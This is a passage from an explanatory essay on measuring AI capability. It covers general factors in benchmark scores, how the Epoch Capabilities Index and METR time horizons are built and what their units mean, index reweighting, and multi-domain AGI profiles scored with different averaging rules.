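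Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from subtracting the first component from the scores on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores are negative, and the average correlation is −0.24. He concludes that improving one skill weakens others. Most of this pattern follows from the subtraction itself. When all the benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, as they do here, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on some benchmarks must be below zero on others. With *k* benchmarks and equal remaining variances, the average correlation has to be −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. Krakauer would therefore have found almost the same average even if improving one skill never weakened another.

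Scores on competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with scores on graduate-level science questions (0.59), as did scores on school arithmetic with scores on programming (0.53). This suggests that some models are relatively better at hard reasoning and others at following routine procedures. The sample is only 19 models, so the grouping may change with more data.

### One dimension or several

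The number of factors reported depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu's survey of earlier work includes an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors using a more lenient rule than parallel analysis. A strict rule can miss a component that is real but small. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, a fifth of the variance lies outside the first component. That is too much to be measurement error, but it is spread over many small components instead of forming a clear second ability.

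Such small components can be useful for prediction. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once with a single general factor and once with three factors. For the four benchmarks of professional or multi-step work, using three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037. Each benchmark's scores have a variance of 1, so this is about 4 per cent of the variance. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.019 to 0.055, so the gain is probably not due to chance.

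That result comes from linear methods, which predicted best overall. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better than three. Three factors also improved the linear predictions for the other eight benchmarks, and parallel analysis gave no sign that the professional tasks form a separate ability. Zhu did not hide all four professional benchmarks at once, so each prediction could draw on the other three. A buyer who knows a model's general level can therefore learn a little more from its other scores, but these results are not evidence for a separate "work" score.

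These findings concern average error, so a single number can predict most models' scores well and still be badly wrong about a few, such as a model trained for one purpose. It is also less reliable for tasks unlike those in the benchmarks.

### One underlying ability or many investments

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would explain why the scores rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. This one ability is all that developers can improve, and raising it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

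AI has at times resembled each of these worlds. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played the board game go better than any human but could do nothing else. The early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook systems built for particular language tasks.

Existing benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation, but the two differ on what would happen if someone changed one thing and left the rest alone.

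| Observation | Deep world | Contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on existing benchmarks | Strongly correlated | Strongly correlated |
| A developer trains a model only on mathematics | Other domains improve too | Only mathematics improves |
| Researchers devise a test unlike anything in training | It ranks models in the usual order | It ranks them in an unrelated order |
| A developer stops investing in one domain | Scores there keep rising | Scores there level off |

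Epoch sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and on tasks that a model carries out by itself, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if general improvement raised every skill. But Epoch points out that even this specialised training might improve other skills.

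Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that models were not trained on and checking whether it correlates with the general dimension. This is hard because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for the models. New tests also attract more attention when the leading models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect.

Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test when they adapted three neuropsychological tests for language models. The models had to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening those they had ruled out, sort cards by a rule that changed without warning, and solve matrix puzzles like Raven's. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of ordinary benchmarks, as the deep explanation predicts. But the correlation was only 0.09 for matrix puzzles presented as pictures.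 Even if all ten models took these puzzles, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the 0.09 is weak evidence for a separate visual ability. The 0.86 is not decisive either, because developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles.

A training experiment would be better evidence than any correlation. Researchers could train copies of one model on different domains, then test every copy on all the domains. Suppose a copy trained on mathematics gained 10 points in mathematics. An average gain of 8 points in the other domains would put the model close to the deep world, while an average gain of 1 point would put it close to the contingent one. Because every copy starts from the same model, differences in size and release date could not affect the result.

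Comparisons between existing models provide less direct evidence. Ruan and colleagues found that models trained with more compute scored higher on the general component, even in families specially trained on code, as the deep explanation predicts. But that component is partly based on a programming benchmark, so better coding alone may account for some of the increase.

Other comparisons fit the contingent world better. In the sample Burnell and colleagues analysed, instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning but worse text prediction. Claude Opus 5's uneven gains on two sets of puzzle games, described earlier, also suggest that the benefits of training carry over more to similar tasks than to unfamiliar ones.

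These results fit neither possibility exactly. Skills may overlap, as in Thomson's model of the mind, so that training in one domain helps in some others but barely changes the rest.

The difference matters most for forecasts. If improvement in one domain reliably spreads to the rest, a rising general score is a reason to expect progress even in untested areas. If it doesn't, Epoch AI expects models to keep improving across the board only as long as developers can afford the data and computing power for each domain. The general score could then rise for years and still predict benchmark results very well, while a skill with no benchmark and few paying customers hardly improved.

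## What the units of an AI capability index mean

Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. These scores rank the models. GPT-5 is about 24 points above GPT-4, and Astra is 17 points above GPT-5. The first step is a larger gain in capability only if the index is an interval scale, which depends on how Epoch builds it.

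### From benchmark scores to one number

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, sets out the method. It resembles item response theory, a family of models that place test-takers' ability and test difficulty on one scale and predict scores from the gap. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability, a single number that applies to every benchmark.
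- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose C equals D scores 50 per cent.
- α is the benchmark's slope. If all its tasks are about equally hard, scores shoot up once models reach that level, and the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent.

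When α is 1, the curve gives these scores.

| C − D | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A model that scores 88 per cent is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27 per cent is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. One unit corresponds to 23 percentage points between 50 and 73 per cent, but only 7 between 88 and 95 per cent. With an α of 2, the curve would be twice as steep, and the same two scores would put the models 1.5 units apart.

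The formula also allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a harder one have a slope of 1. Model P takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50 per cent, so its capability is 0. Model Q scores 88 per cent on the easy one, which gives it a capability of 2, and 27 per cent on the hard one, which gives that benchmark a difficulty of 3. Model R takes only the hard one and scores 73 per cent, so its capability is 4, four units above P's. This comparison depends on Q's scores, because only Q took both benchmarks.

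Epoch does this for all models and benchmarks at once. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with three scores or fewer. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

The scores don't determine where zero falls on the scale or how big its units are. Adding 10 to every C and D changes no prediction, and neither does doubling every C and D while halving every α. The paper fixes both by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that, for the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 (medium reasoning) to 150, much as the Celsius scale set the freezing and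 boiling points of water to 0 and 100.

We can roughly convert one version into the other. In the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 (at its high setting) has 2.65, a gap of 0.84. The same gap is 20 points in the other version, so one unit in the paper is worth about 24 points. GPT-4, at 1.60 in the paper, converts to 125, close to its published score.

| Model | Release | Index |
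|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index with new data. Epoch reports that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year, while the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. It estimates that the leading score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason at length before answering.

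The index reproduces benchmark scores well for a single number per model. The formula accounts for an average of 71 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

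### Why order is easier to measure than distance

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Sceptics have applied Michell's complaint about psychology to such claims. They argue that AI capability has no good vertical axis, because every chart plots something related to capability, and nobody knows where the plotted quantity exaggerates differences in capability and where it understates them.

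To be useful, a test score must track what the test is meant to measure, and that must track what we care about. In the theory part of a driving test, marks should reflect knowledge of the rules of the road, and people who know the rules better should tend to drive more safely. Suppose Dana gets 48 marks out of 50, Eli 44 and Farah 40. If marks track safety at all, Dana is probably a safer driver than Farah. But we couldn't conclude that she is 20 per cent safer, or that she is as far ahead of Eli as Eli is of Farah. Those conclusions would require the links between marks and knowledge, and between knowledge and safety, to be nearly as reliable as the link between a weight and the stretch of a spring.

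For an AI index, the first link is between scores and the ability to answer benchmark questions, and the second is between that ability and useful or dangerous work. In the second link, usefulness can rise more slowly than ability at first, or more quickly. Software that copies out prescriptions is useless until it makes almost no errors, so improving its accuracy from 99 to 99.99 per cent may matter more than all the earlier improvement. Software that proposes new antibiotics could be very valuable even if only one proposal in fifty works.

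### What the logistic curve assumes

The first link depends on σ, for which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* chooses a logistic curve for two reasons. First, scores should rise roughly in line with capability unless a benchmark is far too easy or too hard. Second, in practice scores follow an S-curve when plotted against computing power or time. The second reason makes the index's straight line less surprising, because if scores follow a logistic curve over time, undoing that curve gives a straight line. It is still informative that one line can fit dozens of benchmarks of very different difficulty.

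The scores themselves cannot settle the spacing. Give each model a new number, A = e^C, and each benchmark B = e^D. The formula becomes

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark. Here are the two versions for a benchmark with a difficulty of 0, so that B is 1, and a slope of 1.

| Score | C | A |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | −1 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
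| 88% | 2 | 7.4 |

The gap between the second and third models is twice the gap between the first and second when measured by C, but ten times as large when measured by A. Similarly, progress that is linear in C is exponential in A. The data show that capability and difficulty offset each other, but they fit equally well whether the two are combined by subtraction or by division.

Smaller changes to the assumptions also change the sizes of the intervals. Epoch uses the same curve for every benchmark, shifted and stretched to fit. With the lopsided S-curve 1 − exp(−e^x), the larger gap in the table would be 1.4 times the smaller one. However, swapping one ordinary S-curve for another would leave the overall chart looking much the same.

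If all benchmarks had a slope of 1, each extra unit on the logistic scale would multiply a model's odds of answering correctly by 2.7, whether the question was easy or hard. Chess ratings work on the same principle, which is mostly sufficient there because being good at chess is very nearly the same as winning. But benchmarks have different slopes, so a unit of capability changes the odds by different amounts on different tests. Even with identical slopes, the unit would only describe success at benchmark questions. For example, if a model beats a rival on 999 of 1,000 coding problems, that does not mean it is a thousand times better at programming.

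### The same progress in minutes

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work by themselves, reports a different number. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of completing it falls to half. This length is the model's time horizon. The model behind it is

chance of success = σ(α(log *h* − log *t*))

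where *t* is the time the task takes people and *h* is the time horizon. This is Epoch's formula with log *h* in place of capability and log *t* in place of difficulty. METR's chart shows *h* curving upwards ever more steeply, which looks far more dramatic than Epoch's line. Plotted as a logarithm, it too is nearly straight.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts Epoch's capability number, *C*, into *h*, in minutes, using the formula *h* = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58). The paper fitted the formula to about 60 per cent of the models METR had tested and checked it on the rest. Epoch's capability numbers accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in log *h*, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks.

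| Model | Capability (C) | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 8 minutes |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

On Epoch's scale, capability rose by 0.47 in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 and by 0.37 in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5, so progress slowed. Over the same periods, the time horizon rose by 38 minutes and then by 135, so progress measured in minutes sped up. By this formula, the horizon doubles with every 4.5 points on the public index, close to Epoch's rule of thumb of about 5.

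A model with an eight-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as one with a four-hour horizon, even though minutes have a true zero and eight hours is twice as long as four. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale the upgrade was 1.3 doublings, equivalent to six or seven points on Epoch's index, which is large but believable. METR's estimates are very uncertain for horizons this long, and when the horizon is measured at 80 per cent success instead of 50, the same upgrade added only about 40 per cent as much as all earlier progress.

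The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside programmers at tasks taken from METR's code. Each increase in difficulty also seems to multiply the time people need, so part of the exponential may describe people rather than AI. Still, employers pay for work by the hour, so someone interested in economic value might reasonably measure tasks in minutes and count a task twice as long as worth twice as much. This argument for minutes rests on the purpose of the measurement, because the benchmark data fit either scale.

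### Whether progress is speeding up

According to Epoch AI, the leading index score began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon similarly began to rise 40 per cent faster in October of that year. Doubt about the units undermines claims of gradual acceleration more than claims of a sudden change like these, because a logarithm can turn a steadily steepening curve into a straight line.

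A sudden break is harder to remove. Replace C with any smooth, steadily increasing function *f*(C), and the new rate of progress is

*f*′(C) × dC/d*t*

where *t* is now the date. Just before and just after the break, C is practically the same, so *f*′(C) is too. If dC/d*t* jumps by a factor of 1.9, the new rate also jumps by 1.9. A change of trend in one fixed measure can therefore be informative even if nobody knows whether its units are equal. This supports part of Epoch's position, which is that a change in the index's slope indicates faster or slower progress. It doesn't help to compare the slope in 2023 with the slope in 2026, because *f*′(C) may have changed a great deal in between.

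The argument requires the measure to stay the same, but Epoch's index keeps adding new benchmarks. Benchmark designers want tests that distinguish between current models, and in 2024 they produced many new ones in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers began to release models trained to reason at length. A general scale built from these tests gives more weight to the skills that were improving fastest, so its trend could bend upwards even if other skills kept improving at the same rate as before. METR's task set also combines two kinds of task, single software actions that take seconds and much longer projects, and its trend bends near the point where models moved from the first kind to the second.

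Supporters of the index can cite its agreement with METR's horizon as evidence that the two measure something real. The agreement does support the order in which the index ranks models, but less strongly than it seems to, because release dates alone can make two measures correlate. If the index and the logarithm of the horizon were the same quantity, their trends would also speed up on the same date and by the same factor, but the estimated dates are six months apart and the estimated factors differ by more than twofold. Epoch also found an acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks, but none in WeirdML, a machine-learning test. Progress in reasoning-heavy work probably did speed up in 2024, but the evidence for a speed-up in AI capability in general is much weaker.

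### How the choice of tests moves the score

Epoch uses the data to determine how much each benchmark counts. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is simpler. It is a weighted average, and the company chooses the weights. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0, in which four categories each count for a quarter.

| Category | Tests, with their share of the whole index |
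|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects with many files (15%); AutomationBench-AA, routine work across business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source programs (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, jobs done by typing commands (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, research tasks done the same way (15%); the hard part of CritPt v2, physics problems (10%) |
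| General | AA-Omniscience, factual questions scored for accuracy (10%) and for not making up answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, 1,000 difficult exam questions (10%) |

Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train for, make up 60 per cent of the weight. The tests are in English and mainly text. Artificial Analysis reports results for images, speech and other languages separately. AA-Briefcase produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons instead of a percentage, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that this rating has to go through a normalising formula before it can count towards the average.

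The index changed twice in September 2026, within days of the release of OpenAI's Astra. Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1, and the same model scored 53 on version 4.3. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a science test on which leading models had no room left to improve, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf. Version 4.3 added harder terminal tasks and AutomationBench-AA.

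| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

All five scores fell under the new tests, but Astra's fell the least. It rose from fourth place to joint first, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, grew from 0.3 points to 6.

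The published weights show where most of that lead came from. Astra scored 19 percentage points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench, which counted for 10 per cent of version 4.3, contributing 1.9 points. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate, which measures how readily a model makes up answers, fell from 92 to 51 per cent. At a weight of 5 per cent, that added another 2 points. Someone who considers making things up a failure of honesty or caution rather than intelligence could leave that component out and get a lead of about 4 points. Astra did worse than Sol on the company's version of GDPval, the test of professional work described earlier.

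On the current version of the index, OpenAI's model scores 57 at its maximum reasoning effort and 43 at its lowest. A chart of its maximum-effort scores on successive versions, 61, 53 and 57, would seem to show the model getting worse and then partly recovering. Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes, but an average of current tests is a poor basis for a long trend. Epoch's method handles changes in benchmarks better because it estimates how hard each new one is, but it needs the logistic curve to make that estimate.

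### Decisions that one number can support

Some useful questions depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose a new open-weight model, one that anybody can download, scores 147 on Epoch's index in autumn 2026. The first model to reach that level was o3, in April 2025, so the new model is about a year and a half behind. Replacing C with e^C would change every score but not this lag. So whatever the units mean, a government can use the index to measure how quickly advanced capabilities become freely available, and a company can use it to check whether the model it bought two years ago is out of date.

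The index is less useful for choosing between two models near the top. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, so a difference of a point or two may be noise. Models with the same score can also differ in ways that matter to a buyer. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. Astra was better at terminal tasks, and Fable 5.1 was better at long office projects.

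A safety rule based on a general index could miss a dangerous system whose abilities are narrow. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. If a regulator examined only models that scored above some threshold, it might never review a narrow system that was excellent at breaking into computer networks.

Forecasts rely on the units more than any other use of the index does. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extends its straight line to October 2028 and converts the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The forecast assumes that the line stays straight and that the conversion to minutes holds far above the range in which anyone has tested it. A hospital planning its staffing for 2028 would do better to pick the tasks it might hand over to a model, such as drafting discharge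 letters, and measure each year how many of them a model completes without a serious error.

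## Profiles across domains in place of one score

A jagged profile combines very strong performance in some domains with weak performance in others that people find no harder. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, coined the phrase "jagged intelligence" in July 2024 to describe language models that could solve complicated mathematics problems but answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

Examples like this go out of date quickly, but newer ones have replaced them. In early 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd argued in *Do we already have AGI?* that leading models match experts on coding tasks that take several hours and know more languages than any human. He judged the same models worse than almost everyone at organising a job that lasts more than a couple of days, navigating simple websites, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat them.

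Users can't easily predict where a model will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) calls the errors local and opaque, because a model may answer one question correctly and then confidently get a similar one wrong. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic business tasks to 758 consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, the consultants who used it worked about 25 per cent faster and produced better work. On a task chosen to be beyond its abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

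### Depth and breadth

"Levels of AGI" (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, offered an early alternative to a single scale. It rated AI systems on a grid of depth (how well a system performs compared with people) and breadth (how wide a range of tasks it can do). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with abilities about as wide as a person's.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
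|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

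The grid separates a chess computer from a chatbot, which a single scale cannot do without deciding how much weight to give chess. But the grid rates a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that they listed requirements for future benchmarks instead of supplying a set of tests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the grid's treatment of systems as either narrow or general and propose five levels of generality instead.

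The grid is also too coarse to record much progress. According to Todd, its 2025 update still placed no system at the level of "competent AGI", so ChatGPT in 2023 and the far better models of 2025 belong in the same cell.

### Ten domains and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It replaces "most tasks" with a list of ten broad abilities from CHC theory, which arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, and gives each a tenth of the total score.

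| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
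| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

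Each domain's ten points are split among narrower skills. In reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half marks for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), and nothing for adapting to feedback. In vision, it got half marks for perception and two-thirds for producing images, but nothing for reasoning about shapes or scanning a complex picture.

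The tests are descriptions of tasks with a few examples, and a person judges by hand whether the system can do each one. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this method because a fixed set of questions rarely covers a whole ability, and because developers sometimes train models on material very like the test. A grader can reword the questions or use a better test that has appeared since. Two graders may give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and suggest that readers decide whether a particular grader's judgement seems reasonable.

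The rise from 27 to 57 came mainly from reasoning, mathematics and hearing, which each gained six or seven points. Storage stayed at zero and speed did not change. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, so the 57 does not show how current systems would score. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100 per cent.

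### Whether a map of people suits machines

CHC theory comes from correlations among people's test scores, so it largely misses abilities that nearly all adults share. Hendrycks and colleagues partly correct for this by adding tasks that almost anyone can do, such as counting the people in a picture or noticing that a video shows something physically impossible. These additions are sensible, but they come from knowing where AI systems fail, not from CHC theory.

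Evidence also suggests that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) map of human abilities doesn't describe how machines differ from one another. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit four CHC-based abilities to language models' scores and failed. Some domains also mean something different in a machine. Working memory is one, because a language model still has the whole question in its input.

A defender can reply that the ten domains are a checklist. If people use long-term memory to do a job, then a machine with no memory and no substitute for it will fail at that job, whether or not memory is a separate factor among machines. The checklist can therefore show what a machine lacks by human standards, even if it doesn't describe how the machine works. This defence works well for the individual domain scores but less well for the total, because nothing in CHC theory implies that speed and reasoning each make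 up a tenth of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights one of many possible choices.

A grader using the checklist also has to decide how to score substitutes for missing abilities. A model with no lasting memory can keep an entire set of documents in its input, and one that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. Long inputs, for example, take a lot of computation and can't hold weeks of accumulated experience. But people also write things down, and a grader who rejects every workaround measures how human a system is instead of what it can do. Testing each substitute on the job it is supposed to do would be fairer. For example, a grader could check whether a notes file preserves a client's instructions for six months, as memory would need to.

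### How the rule for combining domains decides the result

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. But their total score is an ordinary average, so a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90 per cent. They warn that a kind of amnesia would badly impair such a system, and therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

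Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average instead. He uses a family of averages called generalized means. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*,

M(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies all *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and inverts the result. As *p* falls further, the mean approaches the lowest score in the profile. The lower *p* is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one.

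| Rule | Nine domains at 100, one at 0 | Nine at 100, one at 10 | All ten at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90 | 91 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 79 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 53 | 70 |
| Lowest domain | 0 | 10 | 70 |

The system in the middle column beats the evenly balanced one under the first two rules and loses to it under the other two. Every domain has the same weight under all four rules, so the choice of rule can reverse a ranking just as the choice of weights can.

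Fourati averages M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and calls the result a measure of coherence. For GPT-5, he starts from an arithmetic mean of 58, one point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues report.

| | Arithmetic mean | *p* = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

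GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, so the table gives 16. Setting that number to one-millionth of the full score reproduces his figures. If it were 1 per cent, which no grader could tell from zero, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39 and its coherence score about 36, while GPT-4's coherence score would rise to about 12. GPT-5 would still score roughly three times as high as GPT-4, but the level of each score depends heavily on an arbitrary constant.

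The geometric mean is very sensitive to improvements in the lowest scores. In one of Fourati's examples, an imaginary successor to GPT-5 scores 30 per cent on memory storage and matches GPT-5 in every other domain. Its arithmetic mean would be three points higher, but its geometric mean would be about 55, up from 16. A developer who wanted to raise the geometric mean would work on the worst domain first, whereas a point gained in any domain raises the arithmetic mean equally.

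Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to the model's ARC-AGI-2 results, which were 18 per cent for the Pro version and 10 per cent for another setting. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated tests have no common unit. Claude Opus 5 had reached 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by July 2026, but that result does not show that its abilities were 90 per cent balanced.

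### When a strength can offset a weakness

Fourati argues that people's abilities depend on one another. Reasoning requires working memory, and learning requires storage, so an extreme weakness in one usually impairs the rest. An AI that fails completely at memory or perception therefore cannot be called general, however high its average score. Process overlap theory similarly holds that a weak general process limits people's test scores in many domains.

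A profoundly deaf mathematician would score zero for auditory processing. The arithmetic mean of her domain scores could still be as high as 90 per cent, but the geometric mean would be zero, which is absurd as a measure of general intelligence. She can offset this weakness by reading what others hear. Other strengths help a patient like Henry Molaison less, because hardly anything in everyday life replaces the ability to form new memories.

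Whether strengths can offset weaknesses depends on the task. If a job has several stages and a failure at any one ruins the result, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, and the weakest stage matters most. An agent that reads a contract correctly 99 per cent of the time but remembers the client's instructions only half the time will succeed in about half of its cases, if the two kinds of failure are independent. If there are several routes to the same result, the best one matters most. No exponent suits both kinds of job, and Fourati concludes that no single number, including his own, fully captures general intelligence.

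### Ten faculties with a human baseline

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, does not give an overall score. Ryan Burnell, who led the work, had earlier found three factors in language models' scores. The proposal lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

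To assess a system, testers first give it many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private and having an outside body check the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

Percentiles put all ten faculties in comparable units, which Hendrycks and colleagues' points do not. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on one or more faculties has significant cognitive weaknesses, while one above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. Percentiles also make it possible to check how demanding the second standard is by calculating how many people would meet it.

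Suppose ten faculties all correlate with one another at 0.5, roughly as human tests do. We can produce such scores by giving each person one general quantity *G* and ten specific ones, *E*₁ to *E*₁₀, all drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The score on faculty *i* is *G* − *E*ᵢ, and its median is zero. A person is above the median on all ten faculties only if *G* is larger than every *E*. Each of the eleven quantities is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of that is 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent.

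About 91 per cent of the adults in the sample would therefore be below the median on at least one faculty, and a system that beat the median on every faculty would be more consistently capable than they are. "Significant weakness" would better describe a faculty near the bottom of the human range than one just below the median.

No real system has a profile yet because good private tests don't exist for much of the list, so the three profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are hypothetical. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) identified the largest gaps in testing as learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of these abilities.

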